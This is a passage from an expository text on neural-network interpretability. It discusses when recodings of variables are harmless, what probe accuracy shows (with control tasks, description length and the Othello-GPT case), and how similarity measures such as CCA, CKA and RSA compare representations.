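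The same thing happens with larger sets of values. Multiplication of the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7 becomes addition modulo 6 if each number is written as a power of 3 modulo 7 and relabelled with its exponent.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power, 3⁶, is 1 again, so the exponents wrap around at 6. Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so multiplication modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 after relabelling. For example, 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The exponents of 2 and 4 are 2 and 4, which add up to 6 and wrap around to 0, the exponent of 1. This relabelling scrambles the order of the numbers, so it is not monotone. The powers of 5, which are 1, 5, 4, 6, 2, 3, give another relabelling that works.

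A trained network can use this relabelling. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. After training on 30% of the pairs, it got all the others right. Earlier researchers had looked for regular waves in how such networks represent the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. They found every frequency present, whereas networks trained on modular addition use only a few, and took this as a sign of a more complicated method.

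Nguyen instead ordered the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3, and four frequencies stood out. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 496 had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. The pattern recurred with ten different primes and, for the prime 113, in about 80% of training runs from different random starts. Nguyen did not overwrite any activations to test the account, but a chance fit is unlikely because the ordering came from the arithmetic of the task and not from a search through the network.

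This network multiplies by adding, just as a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. It is correct to describe either one as adding or as multiplying, as long as the description specifies what the added quantities stand for. "The network adds exponents of 3" describes the network's steps, but "the network adds, up to relabelling" omits what distinguishes it from a network that adds the numbers themselves.

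### Which recodings are harmless

These cases suggest that recoding a variable is harmless if the algorithm's steps that use it are still the same operations when written in the new values. A test for equality allows any renaming that applies to both sides, and a comparison of size allows any increasing function applied to both. If the inputs and output of a sum share one scale, the sum allows only a change of unit.

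Suppose an algorithm computes the areas of two rectangles and reports which is larger. For rectangles of 3 by 4 and 2 by 5, the areas are 12 and 10. A network that stores the logarithms of the areas, 2.48 and 2.30, gives the same answer, and replacing one stored value with its value on another input changes the output as it would in the algorithm. The claim that the network compares two areas should survive this change. If the network also stores the sides as logarithms, it adds them to get the logarithm of each area, so the claim that it multiplies the stored sides should not survive. If a later step needs the total area, adding the stored logarithms gives the logarithm of 120, the product of the areas, instead of their sum, 22.

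Experimenters have used this distinction between comparing and calculating to study animals. People and animals find 12 and 13 harder to tell apart than 2 and 3. A logarithmic number scale would explain this, but so would a linear scale that grows blurrier for larger numbers, as Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues point out in *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon*. They therefore gave four pigeons a task that depends on a numerical difference. A bird first pecked one key until it had produced T light flashes. It then chose between a key that gave food after S more flashes and a key that gave food after I − T more.

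The value of I was always twice S. A bird that subtracts on a linear scale should be indifferent between the keys when T equals S, so its switching point should rise as S does. On a logarithmic scale, the subtraction gives the ratio of I to T, and the switching point should stay at 2 whatever the value of S. Brannon and colleagues used values of 3, 4 and 6 for S, and the switching points rose and fell in proportion to S. They were below the linear prediction, at about 2.8 instead of 4 in the first condition.

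Brannon and colleagues limit their conclusion to the stage where the brain subtracts, and accept that other stages may use a different scale. A later study, *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, infers a logarithmic number line from a task in which birds matched quantities. But matching doesn't require subtraction, so a linear scale with blur that grows with the number could also explain that result.

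There is a similar dispute about how language models encode numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a compressed, roughly logarithmic encoding, while other researchers found a linear one. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between two models' hidden states for different numbers. A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one in every layer of the upper half of each model. He argues that the linear findings are compatible with this, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

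Cacioli also shifted hidden states along the direction that tracks a number's size while a model judged which of two quantities was larger. These shifts had about four times the effect of shifts in random directions in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where it was strongest. Even a large effect in the later layers would not have shown that the model calculates with logarithms, because a comparison gives the same answer on any increasing scale. A task that requires adding or subtracting the stored quantities would be a better test, as it was for the pigeons.

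### What a recoding costs

A recoding preserves the result only if the later steps change to match it, and the changed steps may be harder. To add 3 and 4 from their logarithms, a network has to undo both logarithms, add, and take the logarithm of the result. The recoding makes multiplication easy but addition harder. The same happens when numbers modulo 7 are written as powers of 3 and represented by their exponents. To match 1 + 1 = 2, exponents 0 and 0 must give 2, while the answer to 1 + 6 = 0 has no exponent, because 0 is not a power of 3 modulo 7.

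Converting inputs to the new notation also takes computation. Nguyen's transformer has a table with one row of adjustable numbers for each of its 112 inputs, so training can store a function of each exponent directly in the table. For a prime with hundreds of digits, the table would be too large to store, and finding an exponent is so hard that Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way of agreeing on secret keys, has long relied on the difficulty. Nearly all the computation would then be in the relabelling, so it would be misleading to say that the network "merely adds, after relabelling".

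A one-to-one relabelling can do the whole computation itself. With ten possible items, hierarchical equality has 10,000 possible inputs, and a network could store each as a single number from 0 to 9,999 without comparing anything. The correct answer is yes for 8,200 of them. If the inputs are relabelled so that those 8,200 come first, no information is lost, and the task becomes checking whether the new number is below 8,200. The stored number would then pass as a variable in a very simple algorithm, although making the relabelling required solving the task for every input. Requiring a map to preserve information is therefore too weak a condition. Allowing only monotone recodings would exclude this relabelling, because they cannot reorder values, but it would also exclude the relabelling by powers of 3 that Nguyen's network appears to use. A standard therefore has to limit how much computation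 the map can do.

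## What does it show that a probe can read a variable from a network?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's hidden states. For hierarchical equality, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand inputs, records the hidden state at one layer for each input, and labels it with the true value of L (whether w and x are alike). The researcher then trains the probe on these examples without changing the network's weights, and checks how often the probe is right on inputs not used in training. The probe does some computation of its own, so it can easily score well, and it is hard to tell what a high score shows about the network.

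### What different probes ignore

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W, adds an offset, and picks the label with the highest result. If an invertible matrix A turns every h into Ah, a probe with weights WA⁻¹ and the same offset makes the same predictions, since WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. An invertible linear map therefore doesn't change the best score a linear probe can reach.

This holds only if the probe's training doesn't penalise large weights. If A shrinks a coordinate to a hundredth of its size, the probe needs a weight 100 times as large, and the penalty on that weight's square grows 10,000-fold. Rotations don't change the sum of the squared weights, so they still don't affect a penalised probe's score. But rescaling ReLU neurons can change the score, even though the rescaled network is equivalent to the original.

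Nonlinear probes are usually small networks with one or two hidden layers. With enough neurons and training data, they can undo almost any invertible recoding, so they can read a variable from far more encodings than linear probes can.

In the hand-set network of Geiger, Harding and Icard, the first two neurons add up to 0 if w and x are alike and to 1 if they differ, for inputs of 0 and 1, so a linear probe can read L from them. A linear probe could not read L from w and x themselves. Plotted on a plane, the two cases where w and x are alike lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. The linear probe therefore relies on computation the network has done. A nonlinear probe with two hidden neurons can read L directly from the inputs by computing ReLU(w − x) and ReLU(x − w) itself.

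A strong probe's failure can be more informative than its success. The first two neurons are both 0 whether w and x are both 0 or both 1, so this layer has lost the value of w in half of all cases. If all inputs are equally common, no probe can recover w more than 75% of the time.

### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the idea of a strong probe to its limit. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

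I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before the representation R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction loss can't fall below H(T | R), so better probes give closer estimates of it. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

The same view makes the result of a perfect probe predictable. Pimentel and colleagues consider BERT, an early transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Processing a sentence can't add information about T, so the vectors contain no more of it than the sentence does. If different sentences never produce identical vectors, some function can recover the sentence from its vectors, so they also contain no less. The vectors and the sentence then contain the same amount of information about T, whatever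 BERT has learned. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language, namely how far a sentence determines its grammar.

The same argument applies to hierarchical equality. If a network's hidden state differs for each of the 10,000 possible inputs, a strong enough probe can read L and R from it. The probe can also read whether w equals z, which none of the three procedures computes. Such a probe could often read all three variables from a network with random weights, too.

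Real probes have limited training data, and this affected Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because they determine the word. Yet BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque it did 2% worse. For grammatical relations between words, its largest advantage was 12%, in English. The negative results arise because a probe may fail to find information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information, but they did not offer one.

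### How much a linear probe can memorise

Even linear probes have a large capacity. The information theorist Thomas Cover published a way of counting it in 1965. Take points in d dimensions that are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. A linear probe can reproduce every possible two-way labelling of up to d + 1 such points. It has d weights and an offset, and demanding an output of +1 or −1 at each of d + 1 points gives d + 1 linear equations in as many unknowns, which always have a solution. For N points in total, the number of labellings it can reproduce is

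2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that pair opposite corners, as the test w = x does.

Hidden states in many language models, such as LLaMA 3.1 8B, have 4,096 coordinates. If the states are in general position, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 of them without error, even a random one. It can fit exactly half of the possible labellings of 8,194 states, and almost none of the labellings of 10,000, the number of inputs in the ten-item version of hierarchical equality. So at this width, a perfect fit to 3,000 training examples is no evidence that the states encode the variable.

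Testing the probe on new inputs removes part of the problem, because a probe that has memorised random labels can't predict new ones. It doesn't help if the probe has learned to compute the variable from the inputs, or if the test examples share something with the training examples that the probe could memorise, as they nearly always do in language data because words recur.

### Attempts to discount the probe's own work

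In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise labels. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, then compared the results with a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

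| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points more accurate on the random one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4.

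Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different difficulty. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, even though other tests suggested that the probe itself added little. A random tag depends on the word's identity, which the hidden states encode. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easily a probe can identify words, which is a property of the representation.

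Another proposal also measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct them. She can send a probe's weights, then the extra bits Bob needs to recover the labels from the probe's predictions. Or she can send the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to compress the next batch, repeating the process until all the labels are sent. With either method, the code is short if the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states.

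A large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, when it read the vectors that ELMo assigns to words before it uses context. But the code for the random tags was much longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

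Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word vectors with random ones. Probe accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, so a largely random network looked nearly as good as a trained one. But the length of the code used to send the labels in batches grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* against using probes of only one level of complexity. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation of a word is often a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary, which beats BERT. If only accuracy counts, probing becomes ordinary engineering. They instead trained many probes, kept those that no other probe beat on both simplicity and accuracy, and measured the area under the resulting curve. For working out the full grammatical structure of English sentences,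 the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the lists of zeros. In Marathi, fastText was slightly ahead of BERT.

The result depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel and colleagues use, among other measures, the rank of W, the size of its entries and the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels. An invertible linear map never changes the rank, but it can change the size of the entries. They also note that a description length depends on which probes one assumes beforehand to be likely, and that a researcher could tune this assumption to favour certain probes. These methods penalise complicated recodings, but they don't determine how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues find the same trade-off for alignment maps tested by intervention.

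### How researchers check probes now

Control tasks have remained in use longer than the models they were designed for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to words, much as Hewitt and Liang did.

Other recent work designs controls around the specific shortcuts a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels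 among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Papers now often combine several checks on their probes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, with probes given only a random 64-number summary of the hidden state, and with a classifier given only the text. It also tests them on types of scenario left out of training. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses random labels to test whether the number of dimensions alone explains its probes' success. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes trained on shuffled categories score about 0.29, which serves as the baseline for probes trained on the real categories.

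The text-only classifier addresses the argument about perfect probes most directly, because it shows how well a simple model can predict the variable from the input alone. None of these checks can show that the network uses the variable. *Why2Speak* states this and relies on separate experiments for its causal claims.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 tiles and flip the opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions for the next move were illegal.

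Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7%, but on the random network they never got below 25%. Their failure on the random network is strong evidence that the nonlinear probes weren't doing the work of reconstructing the board from the moves. The board seemed to be present in a form that no linear probe could read.

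In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%.

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Reading its colour from the network's own variables therefore means checking whether two yes-or-no values agree, which a linear probe can't do. The last step of hierarchical equality is the same check. The nonlinear probes had been doing this check themselves. Both descriptions of the board are correct, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other without loss. But the claim "Othello-GPT represents the board linearly" is true only when discs are described as "mine" or "yours" rather than black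 or white.

Interventions support the claim that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until their probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without any edit, 0.10 with the added vector, and 0.12 with the earlier method.

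The two methods worked about equally well, so these figures alone aren't evidence for "mine" over "black". Better evidence for "mine" is that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests that it also has a shortcut that doesn't rely on the full board.

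### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first condition, but testing the other two requires interventions.

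To test whether a network uses a property, Harding would make the property harder to read from a hidden state while leaving other properties unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. The property must become harder to read for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network. If the later layers can read only linear patterns, then only linear probes qualify. This gives a reason to limit a probe's capacity that doesn't depend on a preference for simplicity, although Harding leaves open exactly which probes qualify for a real network.

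A probe can read a variable that the network doesn't use. The probe in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77 in the language model Minerva-7B. Removing the direction the probe had found changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than a control intervention did. This is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction, but it might still use the same information in another form.

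Misrepresentation is harder to establish because a statistical link can't be correct or incorrect. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift everything sideways. The person reaches to the wrong side of an object, but their internal states carry as much information about what is in front of them as anyone else's. A probe trained on those states would learn to correct for the shift and give the right position. If a probe does give a false answer, the error may be in the probe rather than the network.

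Harding's example is a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would change the hidden state so that suitable probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original hidden state misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects this one, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

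The Othello edits come close to meeting the condition, because they make the network predict moves for a board that the game never produced. Harding's test would look for illegal moves that the network predicts without any edits, then check whether correcting its internal board stops it from predicting them.

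## What does it show that two networks have similar representations?

Unlike a probe, which tests for one named variable in one network, a similarity measure compares two networks and does not require a named variable. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the hidden states from one layer of each, and computes a score for how similar the two sets are. A high score does not by itself show that the networks work in the same way, or that an algorithm found in one also describes the other.

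The recordings form two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 measures for comparing such matrices. It defines two representations as equivalent relative to a group of transformations if some member of the group turns one into the other. A measure should ignore exactly the transformations in that group. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing an admissible class, often without noticing, because the formula determines which transformations are ignored.

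### Five measures and one pair of matrices

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. One common score is the average of the squared correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the score, because the weights can be adjusted to undo it.

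The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between X and Y after the best possible rotation. It is also unaffected by overall scale if both matrices are first scaled to the same norm. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not depend on rotation or overall scale either, but it compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network's representation with how similar that pair is in the other's.

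Neuroscientists often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distance between the hidden states for each pair of inputs and correlates the two networks' lists. The rank-based version uses only the order of the distances, so applying an increasing function to them doesn't change the score. A monotone reparametrization of a variable can still change the score, because it can change the order of the distances. For example, a network that stores 2, 8 and 16 instead of 1, 3 and 4 keeps the values in order but moves the larger gap from the first two values to the last two.

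Neuron matching pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other and averages the correlations within pairs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this average. Neither does multiplying each neuron's activations by its own positive constant, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Two hypothetical networks compute hierarchical equality, where L and R are each 1 for yes and −1 for no. Network A has one neuron that holds L and one that holds R. Network B has one neuron that holds L + 3R and one that holds 3R − L.

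| Input | Network A (X) | Network B (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs alike | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Only the first pair alike | 1, −1 | −2, −4 |
| Only the second pair alike | −1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Neither pair alike | −1, −1 | −4, −2 |

Every column already has mean zero, as most of these measures require. In the formulas below, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores | Score for X and Y |
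|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p, for the p canonical correlations ρ | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 |
| Rank-based RSA | Rank correlation of the two lists of distances | Any increasing change of the distances | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation, overall scale | 0.78 |
| Neuron matching | Average correlation under the best pairing | Reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | 0.63 |
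| Procrustes distance, with X and Y scaled to size 1 | Smallest ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations Q | Rotation, overall scale | 0.46 (0 means identical) |

CCA gives a perfect score because A's neurons are weighted sums of B's. L is half the difference of B's two neurons, and R is a sixth of their sum. For CKA, the entries of XᵀY are 4, −4, 12 and 12, and their squares add up to 320. Dividing by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, which is about 410, gives 0.78. The score is below 1 because B stores R three times as strongly as L, and no rotation can change that ratio.

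The right verdict depends on where in the network the matrices come from. If the next step is linear, as it is for keys in attention without rotary embeddings, any invertible linear map is an exact symmetry, and CCA is the only measure in the table that always treats equivalent networks as the same. After a ReLU, the exact symmetries include a separate positive rescaling of each neuron. These rescalings can change CKA but not the neuron-matching score. For example, tripling the output of the neuron for R in network A and dividing its outgoing weights by three lowers CKA from 1 to 0.78, although the computation is unchanged. In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, where rotation is the symmetry, CKA and the Procrustes distance are safe choices.

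Researchers often report one similarity measure for every layer. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that RSA, CKA and linear prediction of one network from another are not interchangeable and often give conflicting results.

None of the five measures allows nonlinear maps. An invertible map turns Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit that stores L and the final answer into the "both equalities" algorithm, but the map isn't linear because it has to check whether two values agree. CCA, CKA and neuron matching all give a score of 0.5 for that circuit and network A. The formulas therefore exclude a rewriting that Geiger, Harding and Icard left open, but they contain no justification for excluding it.

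### More neurons than inputs

Similarity measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish some representations, according to a theorem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). The theorem concerns two representations, X and Y, each with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of p neurons. If p is at least as large as n and both have full rank, so that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, then such a measure must give X and Y the same score against any other representation Z.

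The proof takes a few lines. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same with Y to make Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and turns X′ into Y′, so it also turns X into Y. Since the measure ignores A,

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With two inputs and two neurons, for example, X might have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then A equals Y for any Y whose two rows are not multiples of each other. If a layer has 4,096 coordinates and a researcher records it on 3,000 inputs, a trained network and a random one will normally get the same score. For the same reason, a linear probe of that width can fit arbitrary labels for 3,000 inputs.

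More inputs remove this problem, and they are easy to get from text. But Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA doesn't account for how much the hidden states vary along each direction, which more inputs don't fix. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Yet CCA gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest. Linear CKA is close to a version of CCA that weights each direction by its variance.

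To test the measures, they trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |

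CKA's lead did not carry over to transformers. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten translation models over 75,804 tokens. When they recorded the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, CCA with squared correlations found the right layer 95.3% of the time, while linear CKA found it 86.0% of the time. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job. It measures how well a score matches up layers from networks trained the same way, but such networks can still implement different algorithms.

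Kornblith and colleagues add that a similarity measure should not ignore the scale of different directions, because training depends on it. Like Adam's dependence on the choice of axes, this dependence matters more for studying training than for describing what a finished network computes.

At the other extreme, mutual information is unchanged by any invertible map, even a nonlinear one. Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for measuring similarity between representations because, if every layer of a network is invertible, any two layers share all their information. Pimentel and colleagues' perfect probe was uninformative for much the same reason.

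### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's hidden states can vary while its outputs stay the same. They studied two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x for an input x. Because the layers are linear, W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden states. The first layer can also pass on input features that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels them. Together, these freedoms allow almost any hidden states. In a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solved the task perfectly while making the items' hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

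They then moved networks at random among such solutions and compared them along the way. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. How well one network's hidden states predicted another's depended mainly on what kind of solution each had reached, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

The freedom shrinks if the solution must also keep its hidden states and output weights as small as possible. All such solutions for a given task have the same distances between inputs, and RSA compares them reliably. These are also the solutions that best withstand random noise in the weights. Noise in W₂ does more damage when the hidden states are large, and noise in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large, so the expected error grows with

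‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X here has one column per input. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs singles out these solutions. If separately trained networks have similar representations, the likely reason is therefore that training favours small weights, not that the task requires those representations.

Nonlinear networks can have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The adjustment did not change its predicted class for any training image.

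Some of these changes are exact symmetries, so a low score for them is a defect of the measure. Others add activity that later layers don't use. Suppose we give network A a third neuron that holds 3 if L and R agree and −3 if they differ, and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron doesn't affect the output, but linear CKA between the old and new versions is only 0.16.

High similarity can also mislead. Two networks may both store L and R exactly as network A does, but one answers yes when L and R agree, while the other answers yes only when both are yes. These hidden states get a perfect score on every measure because the networks differ in later layers. Klabunde and colleagues conclude more generally that similarity of representations and similarity of outputs need not correlate.

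*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to contradict this because it derives functional similarity from representational similarity, but the disagreement is about definitions. The paper uses "functional" to refer to what the representations preserve for a task. It treats representational similarity as functional similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the whole input, and shows that similarity on that task carries over to every task whose answer depends only on the input. The two networks with identical L and R are similar in this sense, because either answer could be worked out from either hidden state.

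### Large signals and small ones

Measuring similarity by weighting directions by variance gives larger signals more importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which larger signals don't matter more. One network learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that was linear in the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear, and it reported both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although the final step treats the two alike.

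RSA therefore made this network look much like networks trained only on the easy feature and very unlike those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features also resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. A researcher who relied on these scores would have grouped together networks that compute different functions.

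The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. The rest arises because a nonlinear feature can have several codes that no linear map connects. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive or, which tests whether two binary values differ, so their point applies directly to L.

The hand-set network's two neurons for L detect the two ways in which w and x can differ, so they respond identically to the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1. A different network could have one neuron that is active when both w and x are 0 and another that is active when both are 1. These neurons would distinguish 0, 0 from 1, 1 but not 0, 1 from 1, 0. In either network, the sum of the two neurons' activations determines L, but no function can fully convert one network's code into the other's. If the four inputs are equally common, CCA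 is 0.5 and linear CKA is only 0.2, although both networks compute L and make it available to the next layer.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better measure would solve the problem. Measures that depend less obviously on variance showed similar biases, and ignoring variance altogether would give equal weight to the many directions that are just noise.

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Decrypting the result of each step gives the result of the same step in the original calculation, but the encrypted states are designed to look random to anyone without the key. The encrypted system implements the original algorithm if decryption is an admissible map, yet no ordinary similarity score would detect the match. Such systems are too slow for most practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to work this way.

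### Comparing sets of implementations

A single similarity score between two networks reflects both differences in their algorithms and differences in how they encode the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva try to separate the two by asking how much representations vary among networks that share an algorithm. They count two algorithmic descriptions (interpretations) as equivalent if the same networks (implementations) fit both. They say informally that if two models use the same interpretation, suitable changes to one should make its representations look like the other's.

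Their procedure, Congruity, estimates this without anyone having to describe the algorithm:

1. Find parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them to produce variants that should still have the same interpretation.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Check whether the first network's variants are closer to each other than to the outsider. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which they are.
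3. Do the same with the roles reversed to get p₂.
4. Compute the congruity, 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If both networks' variants come from the same set, the outsider is equally likely to be closer or farther, so both shares are about one half and congruity is 1. If each network's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the outsider, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

The formula can also give 1 for networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants form a tight cluster, and the second's are scattered widely around it. The first network's variants are always closer to each other than to the second's, so p₁ is 1. The second network's variants are closer to the cluster than to each other, so p₂ is 0, and congruity is 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such a case.

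Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on their six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. One sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeated counts. They wrote each procedure in RASP, a language whose programs can be compiled into transformer weights. For each procedure, they then trained 100 transformers, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, to respond to interventions as the compiled original does. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

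Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures, which makes sense because they share their first step, and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The outputs were nearly the same throughout, so congruity detected something about how the networks work. But all 100 networks for a procedure had learned to imitate the same original, so the test does not establish that networks which arrived at a procedure independently would also score high.

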